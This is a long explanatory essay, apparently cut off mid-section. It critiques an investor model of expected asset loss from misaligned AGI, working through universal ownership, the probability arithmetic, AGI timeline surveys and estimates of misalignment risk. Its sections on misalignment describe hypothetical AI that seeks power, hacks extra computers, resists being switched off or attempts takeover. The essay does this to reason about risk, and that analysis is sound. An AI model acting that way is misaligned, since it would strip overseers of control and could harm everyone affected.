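# Estimating the expected loss of asset value from misaligned AGI

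## What does the model calculate, and where does it come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, though definitions vary, including across surveys that ask when it will arrive. Misaligned AGI is AGI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. Most writing about it concerns what it might do to people, including killing them. It would presumably also affect the value of shares, bonds and buildings. An investor can at least try to estimate the expected loss by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the loss in that outcome and adding up the results. The investor can then ask how much return would be worth giving up to make the loss less likely.

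Sanjay, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, tried to estimate the expected loss of asset value from misaligned AGI. *Socially responsible investing*, the forum's index of posts on that subject, dates the piece to 9 April 2022. Christopher Chan's *From voluntary to mandatory* (2023) gives the author's surname as Joshi. SoGive, a group that advises donors, lists Sanjay Joshi as its founder, with nearly two decades of analytical work in finance.

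Most of the post is about other topics, mainly climate change. The AGI model takes up six lines of a table, under a heading that describes it as "not at all rigorous, quick and dirty". Sanjay adds that the assumptions were not carefully checked and that nobody should treat the model as definitive. It would be unfair to hold Sanjay to the numbers, but the structure can be judged separately, because the way the model turns three probabilities into a price that investors should be willing to pay is right or wrong whatever the numbers are.

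### Universal ownership and loss appetite

The model applies universal ownership, an idea from investing. A universal owner is an investor so large and diversified that harm from one of its holdings lowers the value of its others. Big pension funds and insurers are the usual examples. *Universal Owners and Climate Change* (Gosling, 2024) traces the idea to a 1996 book by Monks and Minow, and mentions that the manager of Norway's sovereign wealth fund describes itself as a universal owner. *Universal Ownership* (2011), a report by the UN-backed finance initiatives UNEP FI and UN PRI, uses the idea to argue that large investors will end up paying for the environmental damage caused by the companies they own. Sanjay arrived at the idea independently and learned its name later.

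Unlike an ordinary shareholder, a universal owner may not want each company to earn as much as it can. If an oil company's emissions damage the food companies in the same portfolio, the owner might do better if the oil company were less profitable.

Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, considered a hypothetical case in which the asset manager BlackRock forced Chevron and Exxon to cut their emissions by 40%, and each company's share price fell by 20% as a result. BlackRock would lose $6.3bn on the two holdings. Condon then ran a well-known model of the climate and the economy twice, with and without a cut in emissions, and took the difference in damages over a century, discounted at 7%. BlackRock's portfolio would avoid $9.7bn of damage, so the intervention would be profitable. The case is oversimplified, as Condon acknowledges, but it shows how the trade works. Condon did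 not calculate the break-even point, but it follows from these figures. If a 20% fall costs $6.3bn, the two holdings must be worth about $31.5bn, so they could fall by about 31% before the trade stopped being profitable.

Sanjay calls that limit a loss appetite. It is the most an investor would give up on some holdings to protect the value of the whole portfolio. The argument depends on it because an investor can influence a company's managers only by being willing to accept less profit from the company. If both want the highest possible profit, the managers would already do anything the investor might ask.

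It also addresses a legal concern. In most countries, pension trustees and others who invest on behalf of clients may not sacrifice returns for a good cause unless the clients have clearly told them to. But Gosling explains that their duty concerns the returns of the whole portfolio, so they may accept a loss on one holding if the portfolio gains overall. This is why the model counts only money, although Sanjay calls it "crazily conservative" to assume that an investor facing misaligned AGI would care about nothing but the financial loss.

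How much an investor can afford to lose on a company depends heavily on its weight in the portfolio. In *ESG investing isn't high impact but it could be*, an earlier post from March 2021 on environmental, social and governance investing, Sanjay used invented numbers to illustrate a trade in which the investor loses 50% on one "bad egg" and gains 3% on everything else. The loss and gain cancel out if the bad egg makes up about 5.7% of the portfolio. If it makes up 10%, the investor loses 5% of the portfolio to gain 2.7%.

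A loss appetite describes only the investor's finances, and what benefits a universal owner may not benefit everyone else. A commenter under the 2022 post objected that a company's largest effect on other companies is usually its effect on competitors, so an investor who owns all the competitors might prefer that they stop competing and raise prices. Sanjay replied that the same investor also owns the businesses that would suffer when customers had less to spend, but conceded that it was unclear which effect would be larger. Condon also finds the net effect of such ownership on welfare ambiguous.

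Some investors have since applied the idea to AI, though they are still a minority. Railpen, a British pension investor, writes of the change that "universal owners of assets need to see" in how companies manage AI risks, and has helped build a framework for assessing them. *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, draws on roundtables with 62 institutional investors and describes a field that has so far paid little attention to what investors can do.

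### The six lines

Here is the model, with a fund of £100bn added to make the percentages concrete.

| Line | Meaning | Original figure | For a fund of £100bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Probability of AGI in the coming decades | 20% | |
| B | Probability that it is misaligned, given AGI and no extra push on alignment | 50% | |
| C | Probability that owners lose all the value of their assets, given misaligned AGI | 50% | |
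| D | Expected loss across the portfolio (A × B × C) | 5% | £5bn |
| E | Share of the portfolio in companies doing AI work | 20% | £20bn |
| F | Loss appetite on those companies (D / E) | 25% | £5bn out of £20bn |

Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and AGI arrives in 20 of them. It is misaligned in 10 of those 20, and in 5 of those 10 the fund loses its entire £100bn. The other 95 futures count as zero loss, including the 10 in which AGI arrives and does what its makers intended. The total loss is £500bn, an average of £5bn per future, although in any one future the fund loses either £100bn or nothing.

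Suppose the fund could remove the danger by giving up some of the value of its AI companies. Giving up £5bn for certain would leave it as well off, on average, as doing nothing, so £5bn is the most it should pay. That is 25% of the £20bn it holds in AI companies. The percentage is high because these holdings make up only a fifth of the portfolio but bear the whole cost of protecting it.

Sanjay concludes that investors should accept returns up to 25 percentage points lower on these companies, as long as the money makes misaligned AGI less likely.

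### Why the probabilities multiply

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another has happened. Lines B and C are both conditional, and the multiplication depends on it. With a vertical bar to mean "given", the rule is:

P(AGI, misaligned, total loss) = P(AGI) × P(misaligned | AGI) × P(total loss | misaligned AGI)

With the original figures that is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05.

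This is easy to get wrong when the numbers come from different sources. Suppose an expert puts the chance of misaligned AGI in the coming decades at 10%. That matches the table, where A times B is 10%. But the expert's figure already allows for the possibility that AGI never arrives, so entering it in line B would count that possibility twice and give an expected loss of 1% instead of 5%. A similar mistake is possible in line C, which is the chance that a diversified fund loses everything once a misaligned AGI exists. That could be much larger than the chance that the fund loses everything for any reason, which is presumably small.

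The rule works even if the three events are dependent, which they almost certainly are. AGI that arrives soon might be more likely to be misaligned, since researchers would have had less time to work on the problem. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, with a 70% chance of misalignment if AGI comes early and 30% if it comes late. Line B is then the average, 50%, and the multiplication still holds.

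The rule does require all three lines to concern the same AGI over the same period. If a forecaster fills in line A while thinking of software that can do most office jobs, and line C while thinking of a machine that could seize control of the world, multiplying the estimates does not give the probability of any particular outcome.

### The half of the comparison that the table covers

Sanjay's full method has three steps. First, the investor chooses an action for companies to take. Second, the investor models what the action would cost those companies and what it would be worth to the whole portfolio, adjusting because older savers may bear the cost while younger ones receive the benefit. Third, the investor compares the cost with the benefit and pushes for the action if the benefit is larger.

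For AGI, the action is to get companies such as Alphabet, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft to do substantially more to develop AI safely, perhaps by moving some of their engineers onto alignment work. Sanjay lists the possible costs: new staff, slower product development, and profits lost because a safer way of building AI takes longer to pay off. The post gives a draft cost estimate for its coal plant example but none for AGI. The closest it comes is Sanjay's guess that the world spent little more than $100m a year on alignment, if that, when DeepMind alone had spent around $1bn in 2020.

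So the six lines cover only the benefit. They estimate it generously, because no line records how much of the danger the action would remove, and the 25% assumes it would remove all of it. Gosling proposes that any argument of this type needs evidence that reducing the risk would improve the portfolio's returns, and evidence that investors have the means to reduce it. Sanjay's table has numbers for the returns but none for the means, so it gives an upper limit on what an investor might pay without showing what investors could do to reduce the risk.

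### Two ambiguities

Line C is literally the probability that owners lose everything, but the arithmetic would be the same if it were the average share of value they lose. An average loss of 50% could mean a 50% chance of losing everything, a certain loss of half, or a 25% chance of losing everything and a 50% chance of losing half. Line D gives an expected loss of 5% in all three cases, although an investor who hates large losses would care a great deal which was true.

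Under the literal wording, partial losses count for nothing. Suppose misaligned AGI wiped out all asset value half the time and destroyed 40% of it the other half. The probability of total loss would still be 50%, but the expected share lost would be 70%, and line D should be 7%. In describing the modelling task, Sanjay asks to what extent a portfolio's assets would lose value, which fits an expected share better than a probability of ruin. The expected share is also more useful, so from here on C means the expected share of asset value lost.

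The other ambiguity is which holdings' gains to count. When Sanjay explains universal ownership, the investor weighs a loss on some companies against a gain on the rest of the portfolio. Gosling's definition likewise weighs lower returns at particular companies against the benefit to the "remainder of the portfolio". But line D covers the whole portfolio, including the AI holdings, which account for £1bn of the £5bn expected loss. Excluding that £1bn leaves £4bn of benefit to compare with £20bn of AI holdings, which gives a loss appetite of 20% instead of 25%.

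Both figures are correct, as it turns out, but they measure different things. Suppose the fund pays the full £5bn and the danger goes away entirely. These are the expected values with and without the action:

| | No action | Danger removed for £5bn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies | £19bn | £15bn | −£4bn |
| Everything else | £76bn | £80bn | +£4bn |
| Whole fund | £95bn | £95bn | £0 |

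The action costs £5bn, or 25% of the AI holdings. The holdings lose only £4bn on net, or 20%, because they were also exposed to the danger and gain £1bn from the protection. An investor who starts from the cost of the action, such as the salaries of extra safety staff, should compare it with 25%. An investor who starts from a forecast of how far AI companies' expected value would fall, which already includes their share of the protection, should use 20%. Confusing the two could lead an investor to reject a worthwhile action or take one that isn't. For example, an action that costs £4.5bn is worth taking, but one that leaves the AI holdings £4.5bn worse off after their share of the protection is not.

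## How likely is AGI within the coming decades?

Line A of the model is a 20% probability that AGI arrives in the coming decades. Forecasters usually give a year instead, most often the one by which they think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The model needs a probability, so to get A, an investor needs to know how the probability of AGI rises over time and then has to choose the year at which to read it off.

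An estimate of the probability of AGI has to specify a year, because "the coming decades" could mean ten years or forty. In the most useful recent survey of experts, the probability triples between 2039 and 2065.

### From a date to a probability

That survey is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% probability of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

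Those last three figures are conditional, so they need multiplying by the 80%:

- by 2039: 0.8 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%

On these figures, the probability of AGI is 40% by 2050 and reaches 50% around 2057. Sanjay's 20% matches the experts' forecast if "the coming decades" end in 2039, but it is half the experts' figure if they end in 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047, so their probability reaches 40% three years sooner.

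Linear interpolation between the points puts the experts' A at about 14% by 2035, 31% by 2045 and 47% by 2055. The 2035 figure is the least reliable because it assumes that the probability rises evenly from zero in 2026.

Multiplying the median answers only approximates the median overall probability. Suppose the panel had three members. Ann is certain that AGI will come before 2100 and, given that, 90% sure that it will come by 2050. Bob's answers are 80% and 30%, and Cat's are 50% and 50%. Their overall probabilities of AGI by 2050 are 90%, 24% and 25%, with a median of 25%. But the median answers to the two questions are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. The discrepancy disappears if the people who are surest that AGI will come also expect it soonest. That seems likely, but nobody can check it from the medians alone.

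There is also a case for using the mean, which is 46% in this example. Because the expected loss is proportional to A, an investor who trusts all three people equally should average their probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that turning survey answers into a single curve requires judgement, both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves.

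A bigger complication is that the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and when they would agree. Experts could argue for years about a system that already met the definition. The definition also excludes an AGI that isn't on sale, such as one a company keeps for its own use, though it could be just as dangerous if misaligned. Both points suggest that AGI would exist some time before the panel's date, so 20%, 40% and 60% are more likely to be too low than too high as estimates of A.

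### What other forecasters expect

Most of the other recent forecasts are much earlier. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, defined as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033. No one gave a year later than 2045, so A for 2045 would be at least 50% under any of their forecasts.

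In late July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, was 8 November 2030. For a horizon of decades, the spread of the forecast matters more than its median. A February 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of April 2030 and put 75% of the probability before late April 2038. The two medians are seven months apart, so the July forecast probably also implied an A above 75% for 2045.

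Some of the earliest predicted dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This milestone, which is well short of AGI, is the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The medians ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland). The two disagreed far more about how late it could arrive, with Kokotajlo giving a 90% chance by April 2030 and Lifland giving the same chance by October 2070.

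Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) became more confident in November that AGI would arrive soon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. They now put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. They published in a hurry and warn of possible modelling errors, but doubt that any would overturn their conclusion.

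These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much, which may not hold. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing it down. Still, if AGI would otherwise arrive around 2030, a five-year delay would greatly lower A for 2030 but barely change A for 2045.

The largest survey of AI researchers dates from October 2023. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. They asked others about "full automation of labour", meaning that machines could do every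 occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast for that was a 10% chance by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

This table turns the forecasts into values of A. Most of the entries involve drawing straight lines between published points.

| Forecast | By 2035 | By 2045 | By 2055 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | 14% | 31% | 47% |
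| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | over 50% | probably over 75% | probably over 75% |
| AI researchers, 2023, every task (Grace and colleagues) | 30% | 47% | over 50% |
| AI researchers, 2023, every occupation (Grace and colleagues) | just under 10% | 12% | 14% |

### Why the forecasts differ

The bottom two rows of the table give reason to doubt that these numbers can be treated as measurements. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet when researchers drawn from the same pool were asked about tasks or occupations, their probabilities for 2045 differed by a factor of four.

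Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. They told only the people answering about tasks to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people answering about occupations first had to think about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, which may have brought the difficulties of automation to mind. The form of the question also affected the answers. Researchers asked to give a year for a fixed probability put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, compared with 34 years for those asked to give a probability for a fixed year.

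Some differences in definition are more substantive. LEAP's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. That is a high standard of quality, but it leaves out physical work. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, objects that Metaculus's definition includes general robotic abilities but not the ability to carry out long projects, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

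Physical work may explain only a small part of the 24-year gap between 2033 and the LEAP experts' 2057. Several of the AI safety leaders commented that it led them to give later dates, but one put the difference at one to three years.

The standard of quality probably matters more. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how well AI did over 6,000 text-based tasks from real occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks with 88–97% success by 2030. But success here means work of minimally sufficient quality, and reliably meeting that standard is far short of outperforming nine out of ten professionals.

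Forecasts also depend heavily on who is asked. People who think AGI is near are more likely to work on AI safety, attend meetings about it and forecast AGI on Metaculus. The heads of AI companies, who in early 2025 were predicting AGI within two to five years, know what their companies are developing but also need to raise money. Published AI researchers are a broader group, but 80,000 Hours notes that expertise in a type of algorithm doesn't make someone good at predicting the whole field. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia also expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with degrees from North America.

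Much of this stems from disagreement about whether AI will speed up its own development. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the leading companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a pilot study of whether, in the next few years, AI could make six years' worth of progress in two. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. That would triple the pace of progress. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had already about doubled, and considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. This estimate covers only one company, but the evidence has shifted in favour of those who expected a speed-up.

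### How the forecasts have moved

Most forecasts of when AGI will arrive have moved earlier. As recently as 2020, Metaculus forecasters thought AGI was 50 years away. The year by which AI researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which ChatGPT launched. In 2022, 33 superforecasters gave AGI, as Metaculus defines it, a 25% chance of arriving by about 2048. So Sanjay's 20% estimate was unremarkable when it appeared in April 2022.

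Forecasts have moved both later and earlier. According to 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus median moved two years later in the year to February 2026, to 2033, before returning to 2030 by July. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November. Then the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both Lifland's and Kokotajlo's dates for an Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier. Forecasts that change by several years within months are a poor guide to whether AGI will arrive in 2029 or 2034, but a better guide to whether it will arrive within 20 years, because the dates mostly stay well inside that period.

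Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did so to a lesser extent. Todd, one of the more bullish members of the LEAP panel, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. The median LEAP expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 on hard problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd puts the actual score at 53% by the end of 2025.

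Experts' forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) summarises a 2025 LEAP survey in which a quarter of experts gave an 81% chance of AI solving one by 2040 and another quarter gave only 30%. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

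This should change estimates of A less than one might think. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, analysed 421 people's predictions about AI in 2025. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later. Some people have long timelines because they think AI will improve slowly on benchmarks, and they have been wrong. Others expect quick improvement on benchmarks but doubt that this is much evidence that AI can replace human workers, and a high score in mathematics doesn't disprove their view.

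METR's estimate is harder for them to dismiss, because it concerns the pace of actual AI development. It is also too recent for most forecasters to have taken it into account. The LEAP wave, the survey of safety leaders and both surveys of AI researchers came before the summer of 2026, and the July snapshot of Metaculus came before the mathematical results of September and October. The AI Futures Project's November update is the only forecast here that takes the autumn's events into account.

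### A range for the next 20 years

The model can reasonably take "the coming decades" to mean the 20 years ending in late 2046. That period is long enough to matter to a pension fund and short enough for the forecasts to be somewhat informative.

**The low estimate is 30%**, slightly below the LEAP experts' forecast of 33% for 2046, to allow for a long, deliberate slowdown or for physical work proving a serious obstacle. The researchers' 12% for automating every occupation is too low here, because AGI in this model only has to do most economically valuable work, and their colleagues' figure for automating every task was four times as high.

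**The central estimate is 60%.** The LEAP figure of 33% is probably too low, because it concerns when a majority would agree that AGI exists, and because the panel has underestimated recent progress and answered before the autumn. The 75% or more that Metaculus implies is probably too high, because its forecasters are unusually interested in AI. The midpoint is about 55%, and the evidence since July justifies a somewhat higher figure. This is a judgement, and someone who gives more weight to the experts could defend 45%.

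**The high estimate is 90%.** An investor who finds the AI Futures Project convincing would expect AGI within a few years. It could still take until 2046 if, for example, there is a war, a lasting international ban, or some missing ability that more computing power doesn't supply. As recently as August, Lifland thought there was a 10% chance that automating programming alone would take until after 2070.

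## How likely is it that AGI would be misaligned?

Line B of the model is a 50% probability that AGI, if it arrives, is misaligned. Almost any AGI would sometimes do things its makers didn't want, as all software does, so the right value of B depends heavily on how much harm an AGI has to do before it counts as misaligned. The surveys people usually quote measure the probability of a catastrophe, which combines B with other numbers, so getting B from them takes some arithmetic.

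### How bad it has to be

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls behaviour misaligned only if it is unintended and results from a problem with the AI's objectives. By this definition, an AI that tries to make money on the stock market but picks the wrong shares is incompetent rather than misaligned. Carlsmith compares incompetent AI to an employee who gives a bad presentation, and misaligned AI to one who steals from the company.

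Misaligned behaviour can be harmful without threatening human control of the world. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. This AI isn't trying to gain or keep power over people. Carlsmith worries more about systems that do try, for instance by hacking into extra computers or resisting being switched off. Power is useful for almost any goal, so an AI that plans well and has the wrong goals will tend to seek it.

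The choice of definition affects both B and C, the expected share of asset value lost. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures with AGI, and the AGI has an unintended goal in 80 of them. In 40 of those 80 it does serious harm, and 10 of those 40 involve an attempted takeover. The takeover attempts cost investors 80% of their assets on average, the other 30 harmful futures cost them 20%, and the remaining 60 futures cost them nothing.

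| What counts as misaligned | B | C | B × C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended goal | 80% | 17.5% | 14% |
| Unintended goals that lead to serious harm | 40% | 35% | 14% |
| An attempted takeover | 10% | 80% | 8% |

As the definition narrows, B falls and C rises. The first two definitions give the same expected loss, while the third gives a smaller one because it leaves out the 30 futures with serious harm but no takeover attempt. Taking B from one row and C from another causes much larger errors. Combining B from the widest definition with C from the narrowest gives 64%, and the reverse gives less than 2%.

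The middle definition suits the model best because it leaves out trivial faults but includes every future in which an investor would lose a lot. Carlsmith's threshold of $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is a convenient cutoff. From here on, B is the probability, given AGI, that AGI systems with unintended goals together do at least that much damage. C must then be an average over outcomes from a trillion-dollar accident to the loss of all assets.

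The word "together" matters because there will probably be more than one AGI. If ten companies each had an independent 7% chance of building one that did this much damage, there would be a 52% chance that at least one would do so. The chances wouldn't be independent, since companies copy each other's methods, but B should still be higher than the figure for any single system.

### Why a survey of catastrophe doesn't give B

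Suppose a forecaster agrees with all of Sanjay's original figures and thinks investors lose everything if and only if humanity permanently loses control to AI. This forecaster would put the probability of losing control at 5% (20% × 50% × 50%).

An investor who used that 5% as B would calculate an expected loss of 20% × 5% × 50%, or 0.5%, a tenth of the correct figure. The 5% allows for the possibility that AGI never arrives, so the investor first has to divide it by 20%, which gives 25%. Using 25% as B would still give an expected loss of only 2.5%, half the correct figure, because the 25% already includes the chance that misaligned AGI ends in disaster, and multiplying by C counts that chance twice. Dividing the 25% by C, which is 50%, gives the correct B of 50%.

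In a February 2026 survey, the 59 AI safety leaders who gave dates for AGI also estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median estimate was 25% and the mean was 34%. Individual estimates ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%.

All 59 gave AGI at least even odds by 2045, so suppose they thought it 95% likely by 2100. Dividing 25% by 95% gives 26%, the probability of extinction or disempowerment given AGI. Dividing that by the chance that seriously harmful misalignment goes on to disempower humanity gives B. Carlsmith puts that chance at 40%, which would make B 66%. A more pessimistic estimate of 70% would make B only 38%, because fewer cases of misalignment would produce the same number of catastrophes.

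That conversion assumes that misaligned AI causes all of the catastrophes, but the question wasn't limited to AI. One respondent was mostly thinking of dangers such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's humans were gone. Most people who attend a summit on existential risk have also already decided that the risk is high.

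Grace and colleagues surveyed a much broader group of AI researchers in October 2023. Their question was also closer to the model's input, because it assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist. The median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% and the mean was 9%, down from a mean of 14% a year earlier. These figures are already conditional on something like AGI, so they only need to be divided by the chance of disempowerment. If that chance is between 40% and 70%, the median implies a B of 7–13% and the mean a B of 13–23%.

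In the same survey, which is now three years old, Grace and colleagues also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median researcher gave only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less than an even chance. A majority also thought that getting AI to give people what they want, instead of exactly what they ask for, was harder than other problems in AI. Many researchers seem to have expected alignment to be difficult without expecting the failures to be catastrophic, which would mean a high B under the widest definition and a low one under the narrowest.

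### How far apart the forecasters are

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and other threats. They had four months to discuss their forecasts, with incentives to persuade each other. The final median forecast of the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among people who study existential risk in general. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that the superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's minds.

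In a follow-up project, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people who were either very worried about AI or very sceptical of the danger. The worried group put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. But the two groups gave almost the same probability, 88% and 90%, that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The institute's research director, Ezra Karger, described the project in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*).

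Dividing each group's risk by its probability of powerful AI gives 28% for the worried and 0.11% for the sceptics. The gap is as wide as before, so different estimates of that probability can hardly explain it. The groups must disagree about whether AGI would be misaligned, how much harm would follow, or when.

Much of the disagreement between the worried group and the sceptics was about timing. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause either extinction or a collapse in population and wellbeing within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics apparently expect AI to remain safe for a long time after it becomes powerful. An investor who agrees with them should use a low B, because harm in 2400 makes little difference to the value of a portfolio today.

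### One in fifty or one in thirty million

Karger also described an experiment that casts doubt on all such numbers. The institute asked several hundred members of the public for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then gave the same people examples of known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to answer again in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

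The institute changed both the form of the answer and the list of examples, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed, although people often cite it as the effect of asking for odds instead of a percentage. The examples clearly had some effect. When the institute removed the rarest ones in a later test, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have meant only that the risk was very small.

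The lower answer isn't necessarily the better one. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the guess to one in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about one in 50,000. But the true chance of extinction is unknown, so we can't tell whether the examples made those forecasts more accurate or just lower.

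The effect is probably much weaker for B than for extinction. Most people can't easily distinguish 1% from one in a million, but they can tell 20% from 60%. Experts who have already thought about the question should also be harder to sway, although as of 2024 the institute hadn't tried the experiment on them. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about extinction or severe disempowerment in three different ways, the medians were all 5% or 10%. But 51% of those asked about a catastrophe caused by losing control of AI gave it at least a 10% chance, compared with 47% of those asked about a catastrophe from AI advances in general. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, since losing control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Figures for B that depend on these surveys could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

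### Building B from its parts

Carlsmith instead breaks the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones are true. The premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans with a realistic understanding of what power would do for them. An AGI that could do most economically valuable work would probably fit this description.

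| Premise | Probability | Running product, leaving out the first premise |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 32% |
| 4. Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 21% |
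| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 8.3% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 7.9% |

B is the product of the second, third and fourth probabilities, which is 21%, because the first premise is a version of A and the fifth and sixth are about severity. The report is best known for the product of all six, which is 5%. An investor who used Carlsmith's 5% as B would make the mistake described above and get an expected loss about a quarter of the right size.

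The second premise now looks nearly certain. Carlsmith's main doubt was whether planning and an understanding of power would be useful for most tasks, or whether collections of specialised tools would do the work instead. AI companies have since competed to build agents that carry out long tasks by themselves. Raising the probability of the second premise to 100% raises B to 26%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith increased the overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. He must have raised the probability of at least one premise after the first, because the original figures for the other five would give only 7.9% even if powerful AI by 2070 were certain. If the fifth and sixth premises stayed the same, an overall figure of 10% implies a B of 26% if the first premise is certain and 40% if it is still 65%.

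Carlsmith presents these as rough, unstable guesses. Using low and high values for each premise gives an overall risk of about 1% to about 40%. The six premises also miss some routes to catastrophe, so their product is a lower bound. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that this approach leads to estimates that are too low, because people consider what would have to go wrong instead of what would have to go right to make the world safe. The estimates could also be too high, because Carlsmith mostly discusses the subject with people who are worried about it, and suspects that such specific visions of the future tend to be mistaken.

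### The case for alignment by default

Some computer scientists think that AI will turn out well enough without extraordinary effort. The contest essay *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* includes some of their arguments, though it puts humanity's chance of survival at only 10–40%.

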